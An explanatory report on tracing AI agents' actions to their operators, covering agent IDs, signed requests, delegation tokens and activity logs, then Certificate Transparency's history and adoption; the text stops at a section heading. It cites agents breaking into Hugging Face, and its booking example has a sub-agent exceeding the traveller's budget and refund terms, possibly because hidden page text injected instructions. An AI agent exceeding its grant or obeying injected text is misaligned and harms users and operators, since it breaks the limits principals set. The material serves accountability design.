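# Attributing the Actions of AI Agents: Lessons from Certificate Transparency and Email Authentication

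## What it takes to trace an action to an AI agent and its operator

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by acting on other computer systems. It can search websites, fill in forms, send messages and pay for goods with little direction from a person. Attribution means establishing which agent took an action, who operated it and on whose authority it acted. Banks may need it to settle disputed payments, websites to deal with abusive traffic, and police to investigate fraud. After agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that a malicious operator who took care to stay anonymous would be harder to find.

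Researchers, standards bodies and companies have proposed agent identifiers, signed requests, registries and logs. Their usefulness depends on how many agents, websites and intermediary companies take part. Certificate Transparency and email authentication, two older internet systems, faced the same difficulty. Certificate Transparency publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Email authentication uses three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to let a mail server check whether the domain in a sender's address authorised the message. Both systems took years to spread and still have gaps.

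### A disputed booking

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant agent to book a refundable three-night stay in Lisbon for no more than €600. The assistant compares hotels, then starts a sub-agent to handle one hotel's booking site. The sub-agent reserves a non-refundable room for €940 and pays with the traveller's stored card. The traveller disputes the charge, but the hotel has a reservation that looks valid. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which an agent books a trip over budget.

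Someone investigating the charge would need to know:

- whether a person or a program sent the booking request, and which program;
- which running copy of the program sent it, and what had started that copy;
- who ran the assistant and who ran the sub-agent, since these may be two companies;
- which model each agent used at that moment, with what instructions and what tools;
- what the traveller had authorised, and how much of it the assistant passed on;
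- what the booking site showed the sub-agent, including any change of price or hidden text;
- whether anyone has altered the records since.

No single party holds all of this. The hotel has its server records, the companies running the agents may have theirs, and the traveller has the original instruction. Who gets blamed also depends on the details. Suspicion falls on the company behind the assistant if the assistant left out "refundable" when it briefed the sub-agent, but on the hotel if the site raised the price at the last step.

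### Five meanings of "which agent"

People often confuse the model, the configured agent, the running instance, the operator and the principal's grant of authority. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that confusing such levels leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

The model is a large file of numerical weights produced by training. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so knowing which one was behind the Lisbon booking hardly narrows the search. Developers publish model cards that describe training data and test results, but the hotel can't use a model card to check that the software it is dealing with matches the description.

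The configured agent is the model plus everything an operator puts around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. The system prompt, a set of written instructions, defines the agent's role. The harness, scaffold and system prompt can all change from one day to the next while the model stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses in these parts, because an attacker can insert new instructions or steal a password without touching the model.

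An agent instance is one running copy of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. Distinguishing instances matters because two copies of the same configured agent can behave quite differently, for instance when a web page has hijacked one of them. Data centres already know how to identify a process on a server, but a process is not quite the same as an instance, since one machine may handle several users' sessions in a single batch. The people who write the standards have not yet settled how to distinguish an instance from the software it runs. Flanagan reports that participants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, discussed how imprecisely existing identifiers make this distinction.

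The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and holds its keys; much of the literature says "deployer". It need not be the company that trained the model, and can be a person running an agent on a home computer. The operator's identity is often the most useful fact for an investigator, because the operator is the party to call, to ask for logs or to order to shut the agent down. Even the operator's own records can fail to show which agent acted. If ten agents share an API key, a password that programs present to one another, a record of that key could refer to any of them. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

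The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the traveller, and the grant is what the principal allowed. Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes check the grant without learning who the principal is. A service can also identify the calling software exactly without being able to tell whether it should have access. Authority passing from the traveller to the assistant and on to the sub-agent forms a delegation chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

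### Keys, signatures, certificates and domain names

Most schemes for proving which AI agent took an action, and who operates it, rely on digital signatures. An operator generates a pair of matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed the message, but it doesn't identify the signer.

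A key can be attached to a domain name, such as travel-assistant.example. Whoever controls a domain can publish files on a website at that address and records in the domain name system, the internet's directory. If a booking request arrives under that name, the hotel can fetch the public key published there and check the signature. The hotel is the relying party, meaning whoever receives a request, message or certificate and decides whether to accept it. A valid signature connects the request to the domain, but it may not identify a legal person, because almost anyone can register a domain for a few dollars.

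A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates, checks that the applicant controls the domain and signs the statement. The browser then needs only the authorities' own keys to check millions of websites. The authority is the weak point, because if it signs a false statement, an impostor's certificate passes the same check as a legitimate one.

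Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that an ID system for AI agents has to withstand. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the relying party, invent one and claim that a reputable operator issued it, or copy a genuine one and attach it to another agent. Encryption in transit and signatures deal with alteration and invention. Copying is harder to prevent, because a copied ID still has a valid signature. Tying the ID to a particular output or request makes a copy useless elsewhere, but this fails if an attacker has stolen the private key.

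An operator will typically use one key to sign requests from many instances. It can put an instance number inside the signed request, but the hotel then has to trust the operator that the number refers only to this instance. The signature proves that the operator made that claim, but whether the claim is true depends on how carefully the operator keeps its records.

### Identity without a log, and a log without identity

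*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats identifiers, monitoring while the agent runs, and activity logs as complements. An activity log records what an agent did, when, with which tools and under what authority. Suppose that in the Lisbon booking the sub-agent signed its request but nobody kept such a log. The hotel could prove which operator's agent made the reservation, but nobody could reconstruct whether the €600 limit reached the sub-agent. In early 2024, Chan and colleagues found cloud companies offering business customers arrangements with no logging, though Google retained records for 72 hours under one of them. Records kept that briefly could be gone before a traveller notices a wrong charge on a card statement.

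Suppose everyone kept logs but nobody signed anything. The hotel's records would contain a time, an internet address and perhaps a login token. Many users can share an address, and addresses change. A login token works for only one service, so it can't link the sub-agent's visit to this hotel with its visit to another, or with the assistant that started the sub-agent. The operator's log may record everything that happened, but without an identifier common to both sets of records, the investigator has to match them by time and guesswork. The operator of the agent at fault also has a reason to make its own log look favorable.

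With both pieces in place, investigators can trace an action back through several agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, through different operators, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with its call records, each ID links to the agent that started the caller, and the police follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues consider the gain modest, because the police could probably have traced internet addresses instead, so the IDs only save time. The scheme also fails if the scammer picks operators that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses callers without them.

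Neither identity nor logs can show that an action was benign. The booking site might have contained hidden text telling visiting agents to take the most expensive room, an attack called prompt injection. The sub-agent would still have signed correctly under a genuine grant, with every step on record. As Otsuka and colleagues observe, a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. The evidence can also point to an innocent user when a thief uses a stolen ID. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence.

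### How the proposal developed

In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the principal behind it. Identification would stay optional in most settings to limit surveillance, but a bank or tool provider could require it before a high-stakes transaction. Shavit and colleagues expected criminals to forge identifiers, and they noted that some victims never deal with the agent, for example when it helps a hacker write an attack. They also proposed giving users a ledger of their agent's actions. They left open whether internet certificate authorities could be adapted to identify agents.

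Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led three papers that developed the design in more detail. The first, on visibility, appeared in January 2024 and sets out the main choices: which outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it, and whether it should point to one agent or only show that some agent is involved. The second, published that June, proposes IDs that contain an identifier, made up of a system number and an instance number, along with attributes such as past incidents and links to parent and child instances. It recommends limited experiments, mostly where agents move money or contact people.

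By January 2025 the idea had become part of a larger programme. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's ID from identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal person. The comparison is with a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without displaying the driver's name. They also point out an obstacle to adoption that every scheme of this type faces: an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user immediately.

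The same month brought a detailed design for the principal's grant. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. The user logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The service that the agent visits can then check three signed tokens:

- a user token, which identifies the person;
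- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits;
- a delegation token, which the user signs, and which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

In the Lisbon case, the delegation token could include a limit of €600, and the hotel's site or the payment service could refuse anything above it. Vaguer wishes are harder to enforce. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous on their own, and suggest that a language model translate them into formal rules for the user to approve.

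The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, produced guidance on agents as part of a publication with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The second of the guidance's ten principles is "traceable identity". It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, and for credentials that are narrow in scope, expire, and that agents cannot pass to one another on their own initiative. The guidance divides the work among model developers, agent developers, operators and cloud companies. Traceable identity had been one suggestion among many in 2023, but by then it was widely accepted, at least as a principle.

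The practice is less settled. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that other safeguards depend on filling. That month Hadfield and colleagues published a design in which an agent shows each counterparty a pseudonym, and a third party keeps the link to the responsible legal person. They require the design to handle agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. Pseudonyms partly address a privacy concern that Flanagan raised again in December. An agent's requests can reveal what a person wants and under what constraints. A flight request, for example, might include the traveller's medical needs and the time of a job interview they are keeping from their employer. Identifiers that let services combine their records of such requests would expose far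 more than ordinary web tracking does.

### What a missing signature is worth

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that carry a checkable identity or appear in a log. Under partial adoption, only some legitimate parties use a scheme, so a relying party has to decide how to interpret an unsigned request. The answer depends strongly on coverage, as a short calculation shows.

Let p be the share of all requests that are abusive, s the share of legitimate requests that carry a signature, and a the share of abusive requests that carry one. The probability that an unsigned request is abusive is then

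P(abusive | unsigned) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

The top line counts unsigned abusive requests, and the bottom line counts all unsigned requests. Suppose a booking site receives 100,000 requests from agents, 5% of them abusive, and assume for now that no abuser signs. These figures are invented for illustration. Blocking unsigned requests would stop all 5,000 abusive ones, but it would also stop legitimate unsigned requests, as shown below.

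| Legitimate requests with a signature | Legitimate requests stopped | Unsigned requests that are abusive | Legitimate requests stopped per abusive one | The same ratio if half of abusive requests are signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76,000 | 6% | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 10% | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| 90% | 9,500 | 34% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 950 | 84% | 0.19 | 0.38 |

When only 20% of legitimate requests are signed, a missing signature raises the probability that a request is abusive from 5% to just 6%, and a site that blocks unsigned requests turns away about 15 honest customers for each abuser. Even at 90% coverage, most unsigned requests are still legitimate. They become as likely to be abusive as legitimate only at about 95%. The last few percentage points matter most, because going from 90% to 99% cuts unsigned legitimate traffic by a factor of ten. Where abuse is rarer, coverage must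 be even higher. If 1% of requests are abusive, an unsigned request is about as likely to be legitimate as abusive even at 99% coverage.

Enforcement means treating requests worse when they fail a check or lack the required proof, and it can be milder than blocking them. Chan and colleagues suggest that services limit the rate of requests from agents without IDs. This is the better choice when coverage is low, since slowing down 76,000 legitimate requests does much less damage than refusing them.

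If half of the abusive requests are signed too, blocking unsigned requests catches 2,500 abusive requests instead of 5,000 but stops just as many legitimate ones, which doubles the number of legitimate requests blocked per abusive one. Once abusers sign as often as everyone else, a missing signature doesn't help distinguish abusive requests from legitimate ones. If abusers sign more often, unsigned requests are less likely to be abusive than signed ones. For example, if 20% of legitimate requests and 50% of abusive ones are signed, about 12% of signed requests are abusive, compared with about 3% of unsigned ones.

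An earlier trust mark had a similar problem. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, often did so without carrying out the checks it advertised. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The parallel is loose, because TRUSTe certified conduct and an agent's signature shows only origin. But the incentive is the same, since a badge is most useful to those whom nobody would otherwise trust.

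For attribution, however, it helps when abusers sign their requests. The value of a is also the share of abusive requests that the scheme can trace to anyone. When a is zero, blocking unsigned requests works best, but the relying party learns nothing about who was behind the abuse. When abusers do sign, the relying party gets a key or domain that it can report or refuse next time, though this helps less if the abuser can easily get another. An honest operator whose agent was hijacked by a web page cannot discard its identity so easily. If hidden text on the booking site caused the €940 reservation, the sub-agent's request would have passed any filter that blocks unsigned traffic, but the investigator could still use its signature to find the operator, whose logs might explain the reservation.

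## How Certificate Transparency spread across the web

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates from its servers. One covered google.com and its subdomains, so an attacker who could divert a person's traffic could pose as Google. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, investigators at the security company Fox-IT, counted 298,140 IP addresses whose users had encountered the false Google certificate, about 95% of them in Iran. They call the count a very rough guide to the number of people affected, because several users can share one address.

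Google had not requested the certificate, but the browser accepted it because any authority on its trusted list could issue certificates for any site. Every site was therefore only as safe as the weakest authority on the list, and site owners had no routine way to find out which certificates authorities had issued for their sites.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but the one for Google stayed in use for weeks, until somebody posted it publicly on 28 August. DigiNotar's logs were little help because they were stored on servers the intruder had taken over. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering and concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. They identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

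Two years later, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities record every certificate in public logs, and that browsers eventually reject any certificate without proof of logging. The proposal, by three Google engineers, left the authorities' powers unchanged but exposed how they used them. An intruder like DigiNotar's would have to log a false Google certificate where Google could see it, or have browsers reject it. Intruders could still avoid the logs unless browsers enforced this rule, and in 2013 almost no legitimate site could have provided the required proof.

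### From submission to the browser's check

When an authority puts the proof of logging inside the certificate, the process runs as follows.

1. The authority prepares a precertificate, a draft of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The draft is necessary because the log's proof has to go into the final certificate, so the log must respond before the final certificate exists.
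2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that connects it to a root certificate the logs recognise.
3. Each log checks the chain and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), its signed promise to include the certificate.
4. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the site owner.
5. Within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, each log adds the entry to its public record. Apple allows logs of this original design up to 24 hours.
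6. When someone visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate contains enough valid SCTs from logs on the browser's own list.

Two of the rules make it hard for a certificate authority to escape blame. The log must keep the whole certificate chain, so that anyone can see which authority was responsible. A precertificate also counts as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so signing a false one is the same offence as issuing a false certificate.

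A public log would be of limited use if its operator could quietly delete an entry or show different versions to different readers. Certificate Transparency guards against this with a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole log into one short value. The tree uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a fixed-length string, here 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The log hashes each entry to make a leaf, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until one is left, the root:

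leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows another. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Changing any entry changes the root, so the log operator commits to the log's full contents by signing the root.

Laurie and colleagues work through a tree with seven entries. The leaves are L0 to L6, and each node above them is named for the leaves below it, so N01 joins L0 and L1. N0123 joins N01 and N23, N456 joins N45 and L6, and the root joins N0123 and N456.

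An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without downloading the rest. For the fourth entry, the proof consists of L2, N01 and N456. The checker hashes the certificate to get L3, joins it with L2 to get N23, joins that with N01 to get N0123, and joins that with N456 to get the root. If this root matches the one the log signed, the entry is in the tree. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. In a log of a billion certificates, it needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

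A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the log signed a root when it held three entries, and that root was the hash of N01 and L2. To prove that the seven-entry tree still contains those entries, the log supplies L2, L3, N01 and N456. The checker recomputes the old root from N01 and L2, and the new root from all four values. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries have not changed. A log operator that had removed one of them could not produce a valid proof, and its two signed roots would be evidence against it.

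Browsers do hardly any of this while loading a page. They check the signatures on the SCTs, which took a median of 1.1 milliseconds in Chrome in 2018, and leave the tree proofs to auditors who can examine the log later. Dana Keeler of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has described the SCTs as countersignatures that spare the browser "the complicated Merkle tree stuff". During the visit, the browser therefore relies on the log's promise to include the certificate. The site owner benefits only if somebody reads the logs and recognises a bad certificate, which has proved harder than it sounds.

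### Three ways to deliver an SCT

A site can deliver SCTs to browsers inside the certificate, in a TLS extension during the opening exchange of an encrypted connection, or in a stapled OCSP response. A stapled OCSP response is a signed statement from the certificate authority that the certificate has not been revoked, and the site's server passes this statement on to the browser.

Embedding only requires the site owner to obtain a certificate from an authority that embeds SCTs. The owner installs it in the usual way and may never learn that Certificate Transparency exists. With the TLS extension, the server has to obtain SCTs and keep them current. This suits large companies that want to save bandwidth, because they can omit the SCTs for visitors whose software doesn't use them. It also lets them replace SCTs quickly if browsers stop trusting a log. A stapled response requires support from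 both the server and the authority.

In early 2018, 52% of the SCTs that Chrome received came inside certificates, 48% through the TLS extension, and only 0.01% in OCSP responses. Chrome has since stopped counting SCTs delivered in OCSP responses. In *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, DeBlasio (2026) announced the change for version 148, due in May 2026. By then, SCTs arrived this way in far fewer than one in ten million connections.

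Embedding spared site owners the setup that HTTP Public Key Pinning, a rival safeguard against false certificates, required of each of them. Pinning let owners instruct browsers to accept only particular keys for their sites, but many found it difficult to set up correctly, and few tried. Google decided to remove it from Chrome. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019), the most detailed account of how Certificate Transparency spread, compares the two systems. It attributes much of the difference in adoption to the fact that one certificate authority or network company could do the work for all its customers.

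### Chrome's requirement, one group at a time

A certificate without SCTs is weak evidence of an attack while many legitimate sites lack them. The same is true of an unsigned request from an agent while many legitimate agents don't sign theirs. In February 2018, about 37% of encrypted connections in Chrome still did not meet its logging policy, and a universal rule would have blocked them. Google instead imposed the requirement on one group of certificates at a time.

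Chrome began enforcing Certificate Transparency in early 2015 with extended-validation certificates, which authorities issue after extra checks on the legal entity behind a site. Chrome normally displayed that entity's name beside the web address. Without valid SCTs, the page still loaded but the name disappeared. Earlier research suggested that users might not notice, but the penalty mattered to the authorities, presumably because the displayed name was much of what their customers were paying for.

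Google announced the plan in September 2013, sixteen months before it took effect in January 2015, but most authorities did not begin embedding SCTs until the final month before the deadline. A few ignored it. Between January 2015 and July 2018, Verizon's certificate business issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates that appear in the logs, and 8,550 of them had no embedded SCTs.

Old certificates were a separate problem because an authority can't add an SCT to a certificate it has already signed. Google therefore shipped Chrome with an exemption list of extended-validation certificates that were in the logs by 1 January 2015 but had no embedded SCTs. The exemptions didn't reduce transparency, since every certificate on the list was already public. At first the list preserved the company name on more than 70% of connections that used extended-validation certificates. A year later it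 was needed for only about 7%, because sites had replaced their certificates as they expired. Google dropped the list in June 2017. Chrome never removed the name from more than 4% of these connections during this period.

The second group was certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Google had begun to require logging from authorities that had issued certificates improperly, and for Symantec the rule covered certificates issued after 1 June 2016. Chrome now blocked the connection if the SCTs were missing or invalid. Soon after the change reached ordinary users that autumn, several popular sites stopped working. Symantec let companies remove full domain names from the logged version of a certificate to keep the names of internal machines private. Some large public sites had selected this option by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. These and similar faults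 made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in the week ending 9 September, and 0.3% five weeks later. If Google had applied the rule to every authority at once, such faults could have hit many more sites in the same week.

In September 2017 Chrome began letting individual sites opt in. A site could send a header called Expect-CT, and Chrome would remember it and refuse certificates for that site that did not meet the logging policy. This let high-value sites get protection before the general rule took effect.

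The general rule covered all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began to enforce it in late July. An exemption list was no longer practical for so many certificates, so Google used the date of issue instead. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. The date was a weaker safeguard than the list because it exempted old certificates that nobody had logged, and because an authority could evade the rule by backdating a new one. Google accepted these weaknesses to avoid breaking sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

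### Who brought the websites in

Stark and colleagues measured adoption with several kinds of data:

- usage statistics from Chrome, which at the time had more than two billion installations;
- more detailed error reports from users who had agreed to send them;
- records from Google's web crawler in January 2018 for three lists of websites, the longest with 1.9 million entries;
- the contents of 36 logs;
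- 75 discussions in Chrome's public help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of encrypted connections and 71.1% of the requests sent over them met Chrome's Certificate Transparency policy. The two figures differ because one connection can carry many requests. Chrome penalised non-compliance on only 15% of connections at that time, so at least 48% of connections complied even though Chrome would have accepted them either way.

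Coverage by website was lower than coverage by traffic, because busy sites dominate traffic. The table shows the share of sites with valid encryption that met the policy, and the share of those compliant sites in each of four groups, which can overlap.

| List of websites | Encrypted sites that complied | Compliant sites: Cloudflare | Compliant sites: Symantec | Compliant sites: extended validation | Compliant sites: GlobalSign |
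|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, 10,000 most popular | 54.0% | 42.4% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Chrome User Experience Report | 36.0% | 26.6% | 37.7% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| HTTP Archive | 43.2% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 15.9% | 9.4% |

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, a system of servers that stands between websites and their visitors, and obtains and manages certificates for many of its customers. It logged all the certificates it served, although no browser required this for most of those sites. Its part was larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out customers who supplied their own certificates, which Cloudflare also logged. Symantec and the issuers of extended-validation certificates were complying with Chrome's existing rules. GlobalSign, another authority, had started embedding SCTs in all its certificates in autumn 2017 because it knew the general rule was coming.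 Few site owners seem to have decided to adopt Certificate Transparency themselves.

These figures come from interested parties. Six of the eight people who wrote the paper worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, and nobody outside Google could repeat the browser measurements. But the crawler method, if anything, undercounted compliant sites, since a site with several certificates qualified only if all of them complied. An independent study by Amann and colleagues, which Stark and colleagues discuss, found lower adoption but also credited large companies' investments. The groups in the table are plausible but unproven reasons for compliance, because nobody asked the site owners.

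The general rule had a visible effect within weeks. In the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required compliance on 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The failures made up only about 0.2% of all encrypted connections, but error reports covered 9,649 different websites, compared with 119 in a week before the rule took effect. The ten sites that caused the most errors, eight of them government sites, supplied no SCTs because their certificate authorities had not implemented Certificate Transparency.

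Stark and colleagues doubt that Certificate Transparency would have spread so widely without Google and Cloudflare. This can't be tested, but the timing supports their view. Certificate authorities had a published specification from 2013, but adoption rose when Chrome's rules took effect or were about to.

### Warnings and the risk of enforcing first

Users often ignored warnings about Certificate Transparency. In one week of September 2018, they clicked through 49.0% of them, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. For warnings about phishing and malicious software, the rate earlier that summer was 4.9%. The screens for different certificate errors looked almost identical, so the wording probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two figures. Many of the errors appeared on sites that people needed, such as government portals and financial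 services. Most were caused by faulty or unlogged certificates rather than attacks, so users who carried on usually came to no harm. Users who learn this habit will also click through when a certificate really is false.

In 60% of the help forum discussions, someone tried or suggested a wrong solution, such as switching off antivirus software. In 19%, users observed that the site worked in another browser, and some had switched. One wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like." Many of these complaints came from a bug in autumn 2016 that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged sites. The forum sample is small and users chose to post there, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

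The first browser maker to enforce Certificate Transparency risks losing users, because if a site fails in Chrome and works in Firefox, the user is likely to blame Chrome. Everyone shares the benefit, because once an authority embeds SCTs to satisfy Chrome, its certificates carry them in every browser. Chrome's enormous user base reduced the risk, since an authority could hardly sell certificates that failed there. A smaller browser would have had less power over the authorities and more reason to fear losing users. Mozilla had built an experimental version for Firefox by 2018, but had kept it switched off for over a year because of an unresolved slowdown, and some of its developers doubted that the security gain was worth the work.

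### Apple and Firefox follow

Apple was the second to require logging. In June 2018, Spann and Basile told the certificate industry in *Apple Program Updates* (2018) that Apple would enforce logging for certificates issued after 15 October. The rule affects apps as well as the Safari browser. Wilson explained in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (2021) that a certificate that breaks the rule can prevent an app from connecting to its servers.

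Certificate authorities had to satisfy both Apple's and Google's rules. From 21 April 2021, Apple required three SCTs instead of two for new certificates valid for more than 180 days. Two days later, GlobalSign learned that it had been issuing such certificates with only two SCTs and that connections were failing, as it reported in *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021). According to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update*, Apple's and Google's rules matched again from April 2022.

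Apple's and Chrome's lists of approved logs can still differ. After Apple accepts a log, certificate authorities must wait at least 74 days before they can count on its SCTs, so that the new list can reach people's devices. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes authorities that used two logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 after Chrome had made the logs usable but before Apple had. Certificates that depended on either log did not work on Apple devices. The authorities could have avoided the problem by using other available logs that both companies accepted.

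Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop computers in February 2025, more than six years after Chrome's general rule. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told site owners that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox without changes. Mozilla added the requirement to Firefox for Android in version 145 (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026). By waiting, Mozilla avoided nearly all the disruption that Google had risked. Keeler considered the design useful but did not dispute an older criticism from inside Mozilla that it is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice.

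Mozilla also avoided assessing logs itself by taking its list from Google's. Other software makers have used Google's list too, and Google doesn't know who some of them are. Google's *Certificate Transparency* site announced a plan to deliberately break the affected apps for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026, to alert developers it had no other way to reach.

### The rules in 2026

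Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now applies to all publicly trusted certificates. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs embedded SCTs from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two organisations must run those logs, and Chrome must still accept at least one of the logs at the time of the visit. The remaining SCTs can come from retired logs that issued them before retiring. Certificates from a company's private authority, which browsers don't trust by default, are exempt.

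Requiring several logs makes it harder to hide a certificate, because an attacker would need SCTs from at least two operators that both fail to publish it. It also prevents one log's failure from disabling thousands of sites. But Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified two logs in 2018, one run by Google and one by Symantec, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have needed new certificates or another source of SCTs. Google had added to this dependence on a few logs by requiring every certificate to have an SCT from one of its own. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that there were few other logs in the early years. Chrome dropped the requirement in April 2022, after it had started to audit SCTs by other means.

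Chrome also stops enforcing the policy if its copy of the log list is more than 70 days old. Otherwise, an outdated browser would reject certificates that relied on newer logs, harming site owners because of a problem on the user's computer. As a result, people who don't update Chrome lose the protection.

Until June 2026, only the browser enforced logging. An authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Google's rules, but Chrome would refuse it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities since 15 June to submit each precertificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. Those that don't could lose Chrome's trust. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that it would log all its public certificates from 1 June, including test certificates. The requirement helps with software that never checks for SCTs,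 because certificates made for that software must now be logged too. An intruder in control of an authority would not obey the requirement, so the browser's check is still necessary.

### Logs without a waiting period

Logs of the original design issue an SCT first and add the certificate to the tree later. In a newer design, the Static CT API, the log must assign the certificate its position before returning the SCT, because the SCT includes that position. Chrome and Apple allow these logs at most one minute to publish the entry, whereas Apple allows older logs a day. Bad certificates therefore become visible much sooner in the newer logs.

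Google introduced the new logs as cautiously as it had introduced the logging requirement. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that Chrome would accept their SCTs from March 2025, as long as at least one other SCT came from an older log. Certificates would then still be backed by a tested log if the new software failed. The condition also gave people who monitor logs time to adapt their tools to the new logs' different data format. By November three operators had new logs in Chrome's list, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the condition. He estimated that even if Google changed Chrome that month, authorities could not safely rely on the new logs alone until mid-March 2026, because outdated browsers would still apply the old rule. Chrome's current policy no longer contains the condition.

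Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, has moved over entirely. It planned to stop accepting entries in its older logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes a bigger change, replacing today's certificates with Merkle Tree Certificates. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a connection that delivers a certificate and its SCTs needs several of them. Under the proposal, an authority would put a large batch of certificates, potentially millions, into a public tree and sign only the root. Each site would then send browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, instead of the usual chain of signatures. Authorities could no longer issue a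 certificate without logging it, because a certificate would have to be in the tree to exist. Browsers would also check for themselves that the certificate is in the tree, whereas today they accept an SCT, which is a log's promise to include it.

Google is again starting with a few large partners. It is testing the certificates with Cloudflare, and each one in the trial has an ordinary certificate as a backup. In early 2027, Google plans to invite established log operators to help issue the first public ones. Other certificate authorities are due to join from the third quarter of that year.

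## Why a public log can miss a bad certificate

A false certificate keeps working after it is logged, until it expires or somebody notices the log entry and gets it revoked. In one recent case, nobody reported the problem for eighteen months, even though the victim was Cloudflare, which runs logs and monitors them for its customers.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

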